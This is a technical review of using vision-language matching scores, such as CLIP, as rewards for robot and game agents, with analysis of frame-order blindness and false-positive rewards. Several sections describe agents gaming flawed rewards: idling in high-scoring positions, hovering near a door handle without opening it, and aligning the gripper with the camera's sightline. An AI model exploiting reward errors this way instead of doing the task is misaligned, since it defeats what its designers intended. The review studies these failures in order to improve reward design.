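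GPT-5.2 seems to have relied on the assumption that a robot makes progress as time passes. Its estimates depended too much on a frame's place in the video and too little on the frame's content, whereas CLIP's score, when averaged over frames, ignores their order. A model that judged each frame perfectly but ignored the rest of the video could score 100 on both tests. A good result on reversed video therefore shows that a model can detect undone work, but not that it would detect steps done in the wrong order.

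*Robometer* and *Large Reward Models* (2026) label the frames of successful episodes by elapsed time, which encourages models to rely on this assumption. Several recent methods try to prevent this. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes a model called RynnValue, whose training shuffles the order of frames. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes training on videos with some segments repeated or reversed, and with progress labels that stall or fall to match.

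Another model in the survey, Robo-Dopamine, compares a picture from before with one from after and outputs a number $H$ between −1 and 1 for the change. If progress so far is $p$, the survey's description of the method amounts to the update

$$p' = \begin{cases} p + H(1-p) & \text{if } H \ge 0 \\ p + Hp & \text{if } H < 0 \end{cases}$$

A positive change covers a fraction of the remaining distance, and a negative change removes a fraction of the progress made. At $p = 0.8$, a change of −0.5 brings progress down to 0.4. Progress always stays between 0 and 1, and it falls when a robot takes a block off the stack.

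All of these methods still need the correct order of steps. Some reward models get it from a language model that splits the task into steps, but a wrong split gives, in the survey's words, "a smooth score for the wrong procedure". For example, if the list puts chopping before washing, the progress score rises steadily while the robot does the steps in the wrong order.

### Video input, training data or loss?

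Video input is necessary for goals that no single frame can show, but a lack of it doesn't explain the failures. ViCLIP, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B all received several frames in the right order and made little use of that order.

The best evidence suggests that sensitivity to frame order depends on training data. Li and colleagues trained a reward model with the same base model, size and design as VideoReward, but used 160,000 automatically made pairs of videos instead of human preferences. In 20,000 of those pairs, the videos differed only in the order of their frames. On new videos, the model's accuracy on shuffled frames was 84.9%, compared with 60.8% for VideoReward. Training VideoReward further on the same pairs raised its accuracy to 89.5%.

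Models probably fail to learn order from human preferences for the same reason they fail to learn relations from captions. On three existing benchmarks, Li and colleagues could predict 74% to 78% of people's choices just from knowing which two generators had made the videos. A model can therefore learn most of those preferences without using the order of events.

The gain may exaggerate what the model learned. Rearranging six segments leaves up to five abrupt jumps, and the model could learn to spot those jumps rather than which events should come first. The test used the same kind of shuffling, so either skill would raise the score. But a model that only spots jumps would miss the error when a robot chops before it washes, because that video is smooth. When Li and colleagues trained video generators on the new rewards, motion order also showed no sign of improving. On a test of motion order,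 the generator scored 19.9% before training and 17.7% and 13.8% after training with the two new reward models. With 181 videos, the declines could be due to chance.

Reversed videos avoid the jumps. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training questions about clips played forwards and backwards, where the right answer changes from "flower blooming" to "flower closing". The clips must be chosen carefully, because many actions look much the same in both directions. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) uses clearly directional processes, such as pouring and melting, in its tests.

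The loss also matters. Zhang and colleagues' loss is the same for a video and its reverse, so no amount of video can teach the model direction. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025), by contrast, a generative model gets a higher reward during training when its answer differs from the one it gives for the reversed video. A second term rewards agreement with the correct answer, so the model can't succeed just by giving different answers.

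Some evidence also suggests that contrastive training is a poor way to learn the direction of time. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared the vectors that video encoders produce for a clip and for its reverse. On one collection of first-person videos, the average cosine similarity was 0.851 for VideoPrism, the contrastive encoder in the comparison, and 0.366 for V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting the features of missing parts of a video. A lower value means that reversal changes the vectors more. But the encoders differ in more than their loss. The comparison is also made position by position, and reversal puts different frames at most positions, so part of the difference may reflect the content of those frames rather than the direction of time. A reward also couldn't use V-JEPA 2's sensitivity until someone connected its vectors to sentences.

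Li and colleagues' model learned from an ordinary comparison of two videos, so a special loss doesn't seem necessary. Most likely, what's missing is training examples in which order alone decides the answer. These are hard negatives for the order of events, like captions with swapped words. For robots, a simulator could render uncut videos of the same steps in the right and wrong order, with a description that fits only one of them. None of the studies here trained an agent on a goal where order alone separates success from failure, so it's unknown whether a reward model trained this way would stay accurate when an agent searches for high scores.

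## What happens when an agent is trained on a score with these errors?

A flawed matching score can make an agent perform worse than having no matching score. When Huang and colleagues added image-text matching rewards to three games, their agents scored on average 41% and 49% lower than agents that had only a bonus for exploring. The errors do this much damage because the agent's behaviour determines which images the encoder scores.

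### Why a rare error can take over training

Suppose a robot moving at random takes a strange pose in one of every 10,000 images, and the encoder scores this pose higher than success. A test set of 1,000 such images has about a 10% chance of containing the pose. But over 10 million random steps, the robot reaches it about 1,000 times, and each high reward makes the robot more likely to return to it. By the end of training, the robot may hold the pose nearly all the time.

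Let $q(s)$ be the share of test images that show state $s$, and let $\epsilon(s)$ be the size of the reward's error there. The average test error is $E = \sum_s q(s)\,\epsilon(s)$. No term in this sum is negative, so

$$\epsilon(s) \le \frac{E}{q(s)}$$

A low average error puts almost no limit on the error for rare states. If the average is 0.001, the score for a state that makes up 10% of the test images can be off by at most 0.01, but the score for a state that makes up 0.01% of them could be off by as much as 10, which is far more than the whole range of a cosine similarity.

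Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study this problem for learned rewards in general. They prove that a low enough error on the test data guarantees a good policy. But a reward model whose error is low but above that threshold can still produce a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because training changes which states the agent visits.

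### Three games with written instructions

Huang and colleagues used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with ladders, ropes and locked doors; a Minigrid task in which the agent has to touch objects in several rooms in the right order; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. The games themselves give very little reward, so the researchers added a walkthrough of short instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder". A program compares the agent's behaviour with the current instruction, gives the agent the similarity score as a reward, and moves to the next instruction once the agent has collected 2.0 in reward.

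An agent can satisfy this rule by standing in the wrong place. If a wrong position scores 0.25 per step (an invented value), the agent reaches the required 2.0 after eight steps there, and the program marks the instruction as done.

The experiments used two reward models. Pixl2R scores only the current frame, while ELLM- scores a sequence of recent frames. Both used CLIP, fine-tuned on recordings of expert play because the games look so different from photographs.

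Before training any agents, Huang and colleagues took matching pairs of recordings and instructions and spoiled them in several ways:

- They played the recording backwards.
- They negated the instruction, for example by putting "do not" in front of it.
- They joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the order on one side only.
- They joined two pairs in the same way, then cut one recording or one instruction.

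The spoiled pairs still got high scores, although the fine-tuning had included similar pairs as hard negatives. Some of this was unavoidable for Pixl2R, because a single frame can't show whether a recording runs backwards. One test is also questionable. If the recording shows two tasks and the shortened instruction asks only for the first, the agent has done what was asked, so a high score isn't clearly wrong.

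Huang and colleagues attribute the high scores to two faults. *State entanglement* means that the score depends more on shared words than on the resulting state, so "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" get similar scores. *Composition insensitivity* means that the score rewards part of a task, or its steps in the wrong order. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may get the reward just for picking up the tool. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents tended to collect reward for the easiest part of an instruction, such as moving in the right direction, and skipped the harder actions that needed good timing.

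### Lower scores, and rewards for falling off cliffs

The table shows how well agents performed with different rewards added to the game's own reward. The score is a kind of average of success rates across instructions, and it favours agents that complete many instructions over agents that repeat a few. DEIR is a bonus reward for seeing new things.

| Added reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter | Average difference from DEIR |
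| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 | −49% |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 | −38% |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 | −27% |

Neither matching reward beat the game's own reward in any of the games. In Minigrid and Crafter, agents with the exploration bonus did much worse when they also received a matching reward.

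The reward's errors were easy to see in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to fetch a key and leave. Huang and colleagues found that it received rewards across large areas of the room, even for falling off cliffs. Their later experiments suggest one reason, which is that a reward that tolerates near misses can reward a falling character for passing close to a place it was instructed to reach.

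The averages of 49% and 41% combine very different results. Pixl2R fell 18% short of DEIR in Montezuma's Revenge but 78% short in Minigrid, where the reward model also missed many real successes. In Crafter, the instructions were part of the problem, because a fixed list can't account for events such as a zombie attack. The results show that these rewards did harm, but not how much of it came from rewarding the wrong behaviour.

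Huang and colleagues also report that agents did badly even with a reward model whose precision was 0.98 on held-out data, meaning that only 2% of its positive classifications were wrong. The reported precision is probably too high, so this may not be a case of rare errors dominating training. For Pixl2R in Crafter, the same table gives a recall of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.90, and accuracy can't be that low if precision and recall are both 0.98. The recall and F1 score together imply a precision of about 0.62.

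### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

A *false positive reward* is a reward for behaviour that doesn't meet the goal, and a *false negative reward* is a missing reward for behaviour that does. Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm.

With almost no reward to follow, learning resembles a random walk, which needs about $D^2$ steps to cover a distance $D$. A distance of 10 takes about 100 steps, but if intermediate rewards split it into five stages of length 2, it takes only about 5 × 4 = 20. Rewarding an agent for following correct instructions can therefore speed up learning a lot, if the instructions lie on a reasonably direct route.

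The paper treats the matching reward as a guess $h(s)$ at $V^*(s)$, the best return the agent can get from state $s$. If success gives a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, an agent that is really 20 steps from success has a $V^*$ of $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. A false positive makes it look as if the agent has finished an instruction and is only 5 steps away, which gives a guess of $0.95^5$, or about 0.77.

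They then use a result by other researchers on learning with such guesses. Let $\beta$ be a number between 0 and 1 that sets how little the agent relies on the guesses, and let $\tilde V^*$ be the best return once the guesses are part of the reward. The loss caused by the guesses is at most

$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{best}}\sum_{t\ge 1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\left[V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\left[h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\right]\right)$$

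The first sum, taken under the best policy, grows when the guesses are too low, and the second, taken under the agent's own policy, grows when they are too high. If the guesses are cautious enough everywhere, the second sum is never positive. A single overestimate can break that condition. The agent is drawn to overestimated states but not to underestimated ones, so it may visit the overestimated states more and more.

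This explains well why false positives are dangerous, but it doesn't prove they are always worse. Low guesses still increase the first sum, and guessing zero everywhere is perfectly cautious but gives the agent no help. The argument also compares upper limits on the loss, and a higher limit doesn't have to mean a higher loss.

The link to matching rewards is even weaker. Huang and colleagues' explicit formula for $h$ multiplies $V^*$ by a factor between 0 and 1, so it could never overestimate, and the argument has to rely on the informal version with 5 and 20 steps. The argument also depends on the assumption discussed earlier that certain states show whether the agent has followed an instruction. That assumption fails when only the order of the steps matters, which is one of the cases composition insensitivity covers.

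### Testing the claim with made-up errors

Huang and colleagues tested the claim directly by building rewards from the game's internal data and adding errors on purpose. One version removed x% of the correct rewards. Another kept all of them but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at places covering x% of the map. Agents trained with the extra rewards did worse than agents trained with some rewards missing.

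The comparison isn't quite fair, because x% of the places on the map is usually many more than x% of the goals. With 10 goals and 1,000 places, setting x to 20 removes two correct rewards but adds 200 false ones. If each goal gives a reward of 1, the false rewards total 20, an average of 0.1 each, which is twice the total for all 10 goals.

A second experiment, in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, avoids this problem. It uses another exploration bonus, RND. The "near misses" reward gives the agent a small amount for coming close to a goal, and the "any order" reward credits later instructions before the agent has finished the earlier ones. Learning speed is measured as the area under the curve of total reward during training.

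| Added reward | Learning speed | Reached the exit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | All runs failed | 0% |
| Perfect instruction rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
| RND | 0.550 | 100% |
| RND and perfect rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
| RND and near misses | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| RND and any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Huang and colleagues treat RND alone as the extreme case of false negatives, since the agent gets no instruction rewards. RND alone did far better than RND combined with rewards that had either kind of false positive. With the "any order" reward, the agent kept following the last instruction, to walk left to the door, without first fetching the key that opens it.

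This is stronger evidence, but it depends on the exploration bonus. Without the bonus, an agent with no instruction rewards never reached the exit. So missing rewards are fairly harmless if something else leads the agent to the goal, but a person who has only a sentence describing the task and a camera may have no other way to guide the agent.

Even with perfect instruction rewards, the agent was slower than one trained with RND. The delay came from the walkthrough's route, not the encoder. The agent followed the walkthrough down a ladder and along a conveyor belt, while the RND agent learned to jump straight to a rope.

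### Accepting missed successes to avoid false ones

A more recent experiment supports the claim in a realistic setting. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) used Qwen3-VL to judge whether a simulated robot arm had succeeded. In a nut-assembly task, the reward kept rising during training, but the robot never completed the task. Qwen3-VL often classified attempts as successful too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object.

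They then improved the instruction that the model receives. A second model gets a demonstration and examples of wrong verdicts and proposes a new wording, and the program keeps the wording if it increases

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge correctly rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips it correctly accepts. Avoiding false positives counts 100 times as much as catching successes, so the search can produce an instruction that makes the judge reject every clip. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeat the search several times and keep the best result.

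On a task where the robot had to put a can in a bin, false positives fell from 26.1% to 0%, while missed successes rose from 0% to 31.2%. The policies still improved. Success rose by as much as 40 points on four Meta-World tasks, and a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a hand-made success test.

The 0% comes from the same three demonstrations that the program used to choose the wording, so the judge may still make mistakes on an agent's own attempts. The agents learned from demonstrations as well as rewards, which probably made missed successes less harmful. But the tradeoff is close to the one Huang and colleagues recommend, and it worked with a judge that makes natural errors.

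### Paying once, above a threshold

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI, changes how the agent is rewarded. They first score a set of recordings that match their instructions, and set a threshold that about 90% of them pass. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time its behaviour passes the threshold, and the program then moves to the next instruction, so the agent can no longer keep collecting reward by standing in a high-scoring place.

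The second part reduces rewards that come too often. Let $p$ be the share of steps on which behaviour passed the threshold for this instruction in the previous round of training. The reward is then

$$\max(1 - p,\ 0)$$

when the agent passes the threshold, and 0 otherwise. If the encoder detects "climbing the ladder" on 60% of all steps, whatever the agent is doing, the reward for it drops to 0.4.

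The threshold limits false negatives by ensuring that most correct behaviour passes, but it doesn't guarantee that wrong behaviour fails. If wrong behaviour scores just as high, the program skips an instruction that the agent hasn't followed.

The table shows the results for Pixl2R.

| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| With a one-time reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
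| With the discount as well | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| With the discount and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| DEIR alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 67% for Pixl2R with BiMI, but most of that gain came from Minigrid, where the original reward had done so badly. Compared with DEIR alone, the full combination was clearly better in Montezuma's Revenge, about equal in Minigrid and much worse in Crafter. ELLM- showed the same pattern.

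In Crafter, the discount made both reward models worse than with no remedy, by 15% for Pixl2R and 12% for ELLM-. Survival there requires the agent to repeat some actions, such as drinking water, and the discount penalises these actions because it does not distinguish frequent false alarms from things the agent should do often.

Huang and colleagues also warn that their experiments may overstate the harm of false positives, because their games have extremely sparse rewards and long chains of steps. Rewarding partly correct behaviour can help exploration, as it did in Lee and colleagues' simulations. They recommend keeping such rewards low enough that the agent doesn't overvalue a partial solution.

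*MARVL* asserts that BiMI hasn't solved the problem of false positives, though its main comparison of training runs leaves BiMI out. It sets a threshold $\theta$ from the other side, using the scores that the agent gets in its first 10,000 steps, when it has learned little. The reward is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\kappa(S-\theta))}$$

where $S$ is the score and $\kappa$ controls how sharp the threshold is. With invented values of $\theta = 0.26$ and $\kappa = 100$, a score of 0.24 gives a reward of 0.12 and a score of 0.28 gives 0.88. This removes most of the reward for ordinary, aimless behaviour. It can't filter out a strange pose that the agent discovers only later, and if that pose scores high, the formula increases its advantage.

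### A gripper that never touches the handle

Mistakes in the score can also prevent an agent from ever finding the right behaviour, even when that behaviour would earn more reward. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated arm on ten Meta-World tasks. The arm got a reward of 1 for success, plus a matching score multiplied by 0.05.

An agent trained on the matching score to close a window moved close to the window but never touched its handle. When the task was to open a door, the gripper moved to where it would be after opening the door, again without touching the handle. One plausible explanation is that the score depended more on the arm's position than on whether the door was open.

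The agent would probably have received more reward for opening the door than for staying in the wrong position. If that position scores 0.02 higher than the positions on the way to the handle, staying there for 500 steps adds 500 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.5, half the reward for succeeding once. But the agent can't learn that success is better until it has opened the door at least once, and the score keeps drawing it away from the handle.

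The table shows success averaged over the ten tasks and five runs of each. LIV is the robotics encoder mentioned earlier.

| Reward | Success (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Matching score only | 0 |
| Success reward only | 37 |
| Success reward and LIV score | 28 |
| Success reward and CLIP score | 38 |
| Success reward and LIV score, with a second agent | 54 |
| Full method with CLIP | 70 |
| Full method with LIV | 76 |

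The first row used Rocamonde and colleagues' method, which had taught a humanoid to kneel. It solved none of the ten tasks, with or without a baseline sentence. The drop from 37% to 28% is less certain. The average with CLIP varied by about ten points between runs, and CLIP didn't lower success at all. A CLIP-based score did speed up learning in *Reward-Zero*, but the agent also had a dense hand-made reward.

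To solve this, Fu and colleagues add a second agent, trained only on the success reward, which takes turns controlling the arm and can move it out of a position where the first agent is stuck. They also train two small networks on top of the frozen encoder. Before the first success, these networks learn from similarity to a picture of the goal. Once there are some successes, they learn to score frames from successful attempts above frames from failed ones, and later frames of a successful attempt above earlier ones.

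The gain from 28% to 76% is large, but the gain was smaller when the position of the goal changed between attempts, with 65% for the full method and 50% for the success reward alone. None of the methods learned to insert a peg or pick up an object and place it somewhere. The full method also needs a true success signal throughout, so it can't help someone who has only a goal sentence.

### Lining up with the camera

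An agent can also get a high score by looking successful from where the camera stands. Suppose the camera is at the origin and looks along the $z$ axis. A point at $(x, y, z)$ then appears in the picture at

$$\left(\frac{fx}{z},\ \frac{fy}{z}\right)$$

where $f$ depends on the lens. Doubling all three coordinates leaves the position in the picture unchanged, so every point on a line through the camera appears in the same place. A gripper 90 cm from the camera can cover a target that is 1 metre away. The picture still contains a clue, because the gripper looks about 11% larger than it would at the target, but that is a small difference for an encoder to pick up.

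In 2025, students on a Stanford reinforcement-learning course saw an agent exploit such errors. A simulated arm had to move its gripper to a red target, and Gemma-3, a generative vision-language model, scored the pictures. Before training, the students checked how well the score followed the true distance. The correlation was 0.6 when the gripper moved parallel to the image plane and −0.2 when it moved towards or away from the camera.

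The trained agent exploited this weakness. More than 80% of its final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight, and it reached the target in only 7% of attempts. When half of the simulations used a side camera instead, success rose to 41%. These results come from a course report that wasn't peer reviewed, and they cover one task with few runs. The students didn't train an agent on this task with CLIP, but the geometry is the same for any encoder, so the problem is likely to occur with other encoders.

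*MARVL* compared CLIP's vectors for images from five tasks, each seen from three camera angles, and found that they grouped by angle more than by task. Moving the camera could therefore change the score more than progress on the task does. If the experimenter chooses the angle at random, this mostly adds noise to the score. But if the camera is on the robot's wrist, the agent controls the angle and may learn to seek the angle that scores highest.

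## Which properties of a task predict success or failure?

Most papers on image-text matching rewards report some tasks that worked and some that didn't. Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid learned to kneel but not to cross its arms, for example. Comparing single tasks across studies should therefore reveal more than comparing whole studies. The failures described so far suggest six properties that ought to make a task easier:

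1. *One frame*: a person could tell from the current picture whether the agent has succeeded.
2. *Large change*: success alters the robot's outline or a large part of the picture.
3. *Plain caption*: an ordinary caption could name the result without a relation, a count or a negation.
4. *Photo-like*: the pictures resemble photographs or screenshots on the web.
5. *Can be held*: the agent can stay in the situation that matches the sentence.
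6. *One step*: apart from approaching an object, the agent has only one thing to do.

None of the researchers sorted their tasks this way. The sorting was done for this report with the results already known, which makes it easy to find patterns that aren't real.

### Does the scene have to look like a photograph?

Minecraft is a good test of this, because its animals, trees and hills consist of coarse blocks. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, trained agents on twelve tasks in the game. They compared the original CLIP with MineCLIP, a version trained further on 640,000 Minecraft clips from YouTube, paired with what the players were saying. MineCLIP scores the last 16 frames together. It compares them with the goal sentence and with other sentences, $N$ in all. If $P$ is the goal's share of the match, the reward is

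$$\max\left(P - \tfrac{1}{N},\ 0\right)$$

so a match no better than an even split earns nothing. For the eight tasks that a program can check, the agent also got a reward for succeeding.

Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, later compared the released MineCLIP with their own version, CLIP4MC, on six of those tasks. The table shows success rates in per cent, with their results in the last two columns.

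| Task | Success reward only | Plain CLIP | MineCLIP | MineCLIP, later runs | CLIP4MC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milk a cow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.5 | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| Shear a sheep | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.1 | 73.2 | 74.6 |
| Fight a spider | 47.8 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 8.8 | 0.0 | 47.3 | 57.4 | 70.4 |
| Hunt a cow | 0.3 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 11.6 | 39.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 0.3 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 28.5 | 45.9 |

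Agents trained with plain CLIP never succeeded at any of the eight tasks, even fighting a spider, where agents trained with only the success reward succeeded 48% of the time. Fan and colleagues suggest that Minecraft's creatures look so unlike real animals that CLIP's score misled the agent. Agents trained with MineCLIP did about as well as agents trained with a hand-written dense reward based on the game's internal data. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.40), but with eight tasks and large variation between runs, the test could have missed a sizeable one.

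No program can check the other four tasks, so MineCLIP's score was the agent's only reward and also determined whether the agent had succeeded. By that measure, agents dug a hole 92% of the time and laid a carpet 98% of the time, compared with 0% on both tasks with plain CLIP. To test how accurately MineCLIP identifies success, human raters put together 100 successful and 100 failed recordings for each task, and its F1 score was at least 97 out of 100. But agents trained to get high MineCLIP scores may find behaviour that MineCLIP wrongly counts as success and that the recordings don't include, so the success rates could be too high.

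Plain CLIP classified recordings of agents trying to find an ocean almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 98. Fan and colleagues think this is because real oceans have a similar texture to Minecraft's. But agents trained with CLIP's score as the reward found an ocean 10% of the time, compared with 33% for those trained with MineCLIP. A score that rises only when water comes into view can separate successful attempts from failed ones, but it can't guide an agent that is still far inland.

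Comparing CLIP with MineCLIP doesn't isolate the effect of Minecraft's blocky graphics, because the extra training also taught the encoder what players say while milking or digging. The humanoid experiment is cleaner evidence that appearance matters, because it used the same encoder and sentence throughout, and the humanoid knelt far more reliably when the colours were more realistic.

Realistic graphics aren't always necessary, though. Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, used the plain CLIP score on ordinary simulator images of a cart balancing two linked poles. Their agent did slightly better than one rewarded using the true positions. In their example pictures, the score rose as the pendulum came upright from either side. But the standard version of this task ends an episode when the poles fall, so CLIP may have contributed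 little to the result, as in CartPole.

### Can the agent stay in the goal state?

Running is the clearest example of a goal that an agent can't achieve by holding a single pose. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, adding an image-text score hurt performance on running and helped on standing, as this property predicts. But the score also hurt performance on sitting, which is a counterexample because a robot can hold a seated pose indefinitely.

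Similar Minecraft tasks can also have very different success rates. Hunting a cow and fighting a spider both take repeated blows, and both animals disappear when they die, so the agent can't stay in a scene that matches the task description. But in Jiang and colleagues' runs with the released MineCLIP, agents beat the spider 83% of the time and killed the cow only 12% of the time. They did even worse with pigs (1.5%) and chickens (0%).

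Jiang and colleagues point out that Minecraft's spiders and zombies come to the player, while farm animals run away. MineCLIP gives a similar, high score whenever the animal is in view, so the agent gains little by closing in. When hunting chickens, the agent tended to keep looking at the sky, which apparently scored well. They blame mismatches between the YouTube videos and their narration. Neither the number of steps nor whether the agent can hold the goal state explains the difference between hunting farm animals and fighting spiders or zombies.

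CLIP4MC therefore treats the animal's apparent size as a sign of progress. During training, if the animal covers too little of the picture, the program sometimes swaps the clip with one that doesn't match the sentence. If the animal covers a share $a$ of the picture and the threshold is $\tau$, the probability of a swap is

$$P_{\text{swap}} = 0.5 \times \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{a}{\tau}\right)$$

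A clip showing a cow at a quarter of the threshold size is swapped 37.5% of the time, so the encoder learns to score distant cows lower. The correlation between reward and apparent size rose from 0.62 with the released MineCLIP to 0.81, and success at the four hunts rose to between 26% and 46%. Part of that gain came from cleaner training data, since MineCLIP retrained on the cleaned data without the swaps reached 14% to 33%.

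A seventh property, whether the score rises as the agent nears the goal, might predict these results better. It depends on the encoder, so it can't be determined from a task description alone and has to be measured on images from along the way.

Tests of matching clips to captions wouldn't reveal it either. Jiang and colleagues found that one way of filtering the training data led to slightly better matching of clips to text, but another led to better hunting. Halfway through training, agents hunted cows successfully 0.7% of the time with the first filter and 15.6% with the second. Each figure is an average of four runs, and results varied a lot between runs.

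### Does a single frame have to show success?

It's hard to test whether success depends on the goal being visible in a single image, because researchers, including Rocamonde and colleagues, mostly choose tasks where it is. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) assume that an image or a sequence of images shows how good a state is, and their method compares single images. One of their seven tasks is to move a glass of water without spilling. A single image can show a spill, even though the goal sounds process-defined, because the glass will contain less water unless someone refills it.

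Fan and colleagues' comparison of two versions of MineCLIP gives some evidence that the benefit of using frame order depends on the task. One version averages the vectors of the 16 frames, which discards their order, and the other combines the frames with a small network that can use it. The two did about equally well at digging a hole and laying a carpet, which leave visible results. Averaging did better at finding a portal, with a success rate of 90% against 37%, but much worse at hunting a cow (0% against 83.5%) and milking one (6.5% against 64.5%).

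That is roughly the expected pattern if order matters more for actions than for end states. Fighting a zombie is an exception: the averaging version scored 72% and the order-sensitive version 47%. Each figure comes from only three training runs, and for the order-sensitive version's portal result, the spread between runs was larger than the average.

### How visible does the change have to be?

In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) compared large and small changes in one simulated kitchen. They recorded a robot's successful and failed attempts to turn knobs and open doors, then used an encoder to rank the frames by how well they matched a goal. The goal could be a sentence, photographs from the internet, or pictures of the same kitchen.

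The method compares changes instead of single states. Write $\mathbf{x}_t$ and $\mathbf{x}_0$ for the vectors of the current and starting frames, and $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{g}_0$ for descriptions or pictures of the goal and the starting state. For picture goals, the score is

$$\cos\left(\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{x}_0,\ \mathbf{g} - \mathbf{g}_0\right)$$

For sentences, the distance between the two differences worked better than their cosine. Both measures test whether the picture has changed in the same direction as the goal, much like the quantity $e$ in the stacking example.

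The table shows the percentage of the 25 frames ranked highest by CLIP that met the goal. The chance column shows the percentage of all frames that met it.

| Goal | Chance | Sentence | Internet photos | Pictures of the same kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burner knob 2 on | 4.9 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 100.0 |
| Burner knob 3 on | 10.9 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 98.0 |
| Left door open | 5.7 | 8.0 | 77.0 | 91.0 |
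| Right door open | 5.3 | 46.0 | 83.7 | 100.0 |
| Sliding door open | 33.4 | 4.0 | 80.3 | 62.0 |
| Microwave open | 8.0 | 1.0 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| Average | 11.4 | 9.8 | 60.7 | 90.8 |

With internet photos as goals, the size of the change predicts the outcome very well. The doors and the microwave scored 77% or more, while both knobs scored less than 18%. With pictures of the same kitchen as goals, the knobs' scores were nearly perfect. CLIP's image vectors must therefore capture the turned knob, but the vectors for photos of other people's stoves don't point in the same direction.

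When the goal was a sentence, a large change in the scene hardly helped. An open microwave is easy to see and to name, but only 1% of the top frames showed one. The frames and the image encoder were the same in each column, so this failure comes from how the sentence relates to the images. This is one of the few experiments here that change one ingredient and keep the task fixed. The comparison still favours pictures somewhat, because Cui and colleagues had 50 goal pictures per task and could average over several. When the frames came from attempts at all the tasks, internet photos fell to 37% and sentences to 0%.

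Cui and colleagues also trained a robot on recorded attempts, with CLIP's score as the reward. It reached 91% of an expert's return, compared with 81% for plain imitation. They used internet photos as goals in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that written goals work. They limit their claims to tasks with an obvious visual change other than a change of position, and they often had to remove the robot's arm from view.

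A test on real video shows that photo-like images are not enough for success. On hand-held clips of people opening things, with frames from other clips as goals, CLIP was right 47% of the time even when all the clips showed the same kind of object. ResNet50, an older encoder trained to classify photographs, was right 90% of the time. Hands cover the object and the camera moves, which may have hurt CLIP more than ResNet50.

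### Are relations always a problem?

Mahmoudieh and colleagues provide the best evidence that relations cause failures. A simulated robot had to push a blue puck close to a yellow one, stack a yellow block on a red one, or place the yellow block to the right of the red one. Plain CLIP failed at all three. In one series of pictures, CLIP's score rose as the pucks came together but dropped in the last picture, where they were closest, much like a drawer that scores lower once fully open.

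Mahmoudieh and colleagues then built a version that learns relations from its own captions:

1. Let the robot move at random and save the pictures.
2. For each object's name, find the part of the picture that contributes most to CLIP's match with that name, and take this as the object's position.
3. Apply a simple rule to the positions. Object 1 is "on top of" object 2, for example, if $|x_1 - x_2| < \epsilon_1$ and $y_2 < y_1 < y_2 + \epsilon_2$, where $x$ is the horizontal position, $y$ the height, and the two $\epsilon$ values are small margins.
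4. Write a caption from the result, such as "red block on top of yellow block", and train a CLIP-style encoder on these pictures and captions.
5. Give the agent a reward of 1 when the goal sentence matches the picture better than a set of wrong sentences, and 0 otherwise.

Agents with this reward learned all three tasks about as well as agents rewarded from the true positions, so physical difficulty doesn't explain plain CLIP's failure. But the new version changed the form of the reward as well as the encoder. Plain CLIP's reward was a raw score, while the tuned encoder's was a yes-or-no result from a comparison with alternatives, so the training on relations may not explain all of the improvement.

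*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* contains a counterexample. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained agents in Playhouse, a simulated home seen from a first-person view, to find an object, lift one, or pick one up and put it near another. They used the yes-or-no reward described earlier, with a CLIP model that had not been trained on the environment. The true reward rose along with the CLIP reward for all three kinds of task, including putting one object near another. Within their training budget, the researchers saw no sign that agents were exploiting errors in the CLIP reward.

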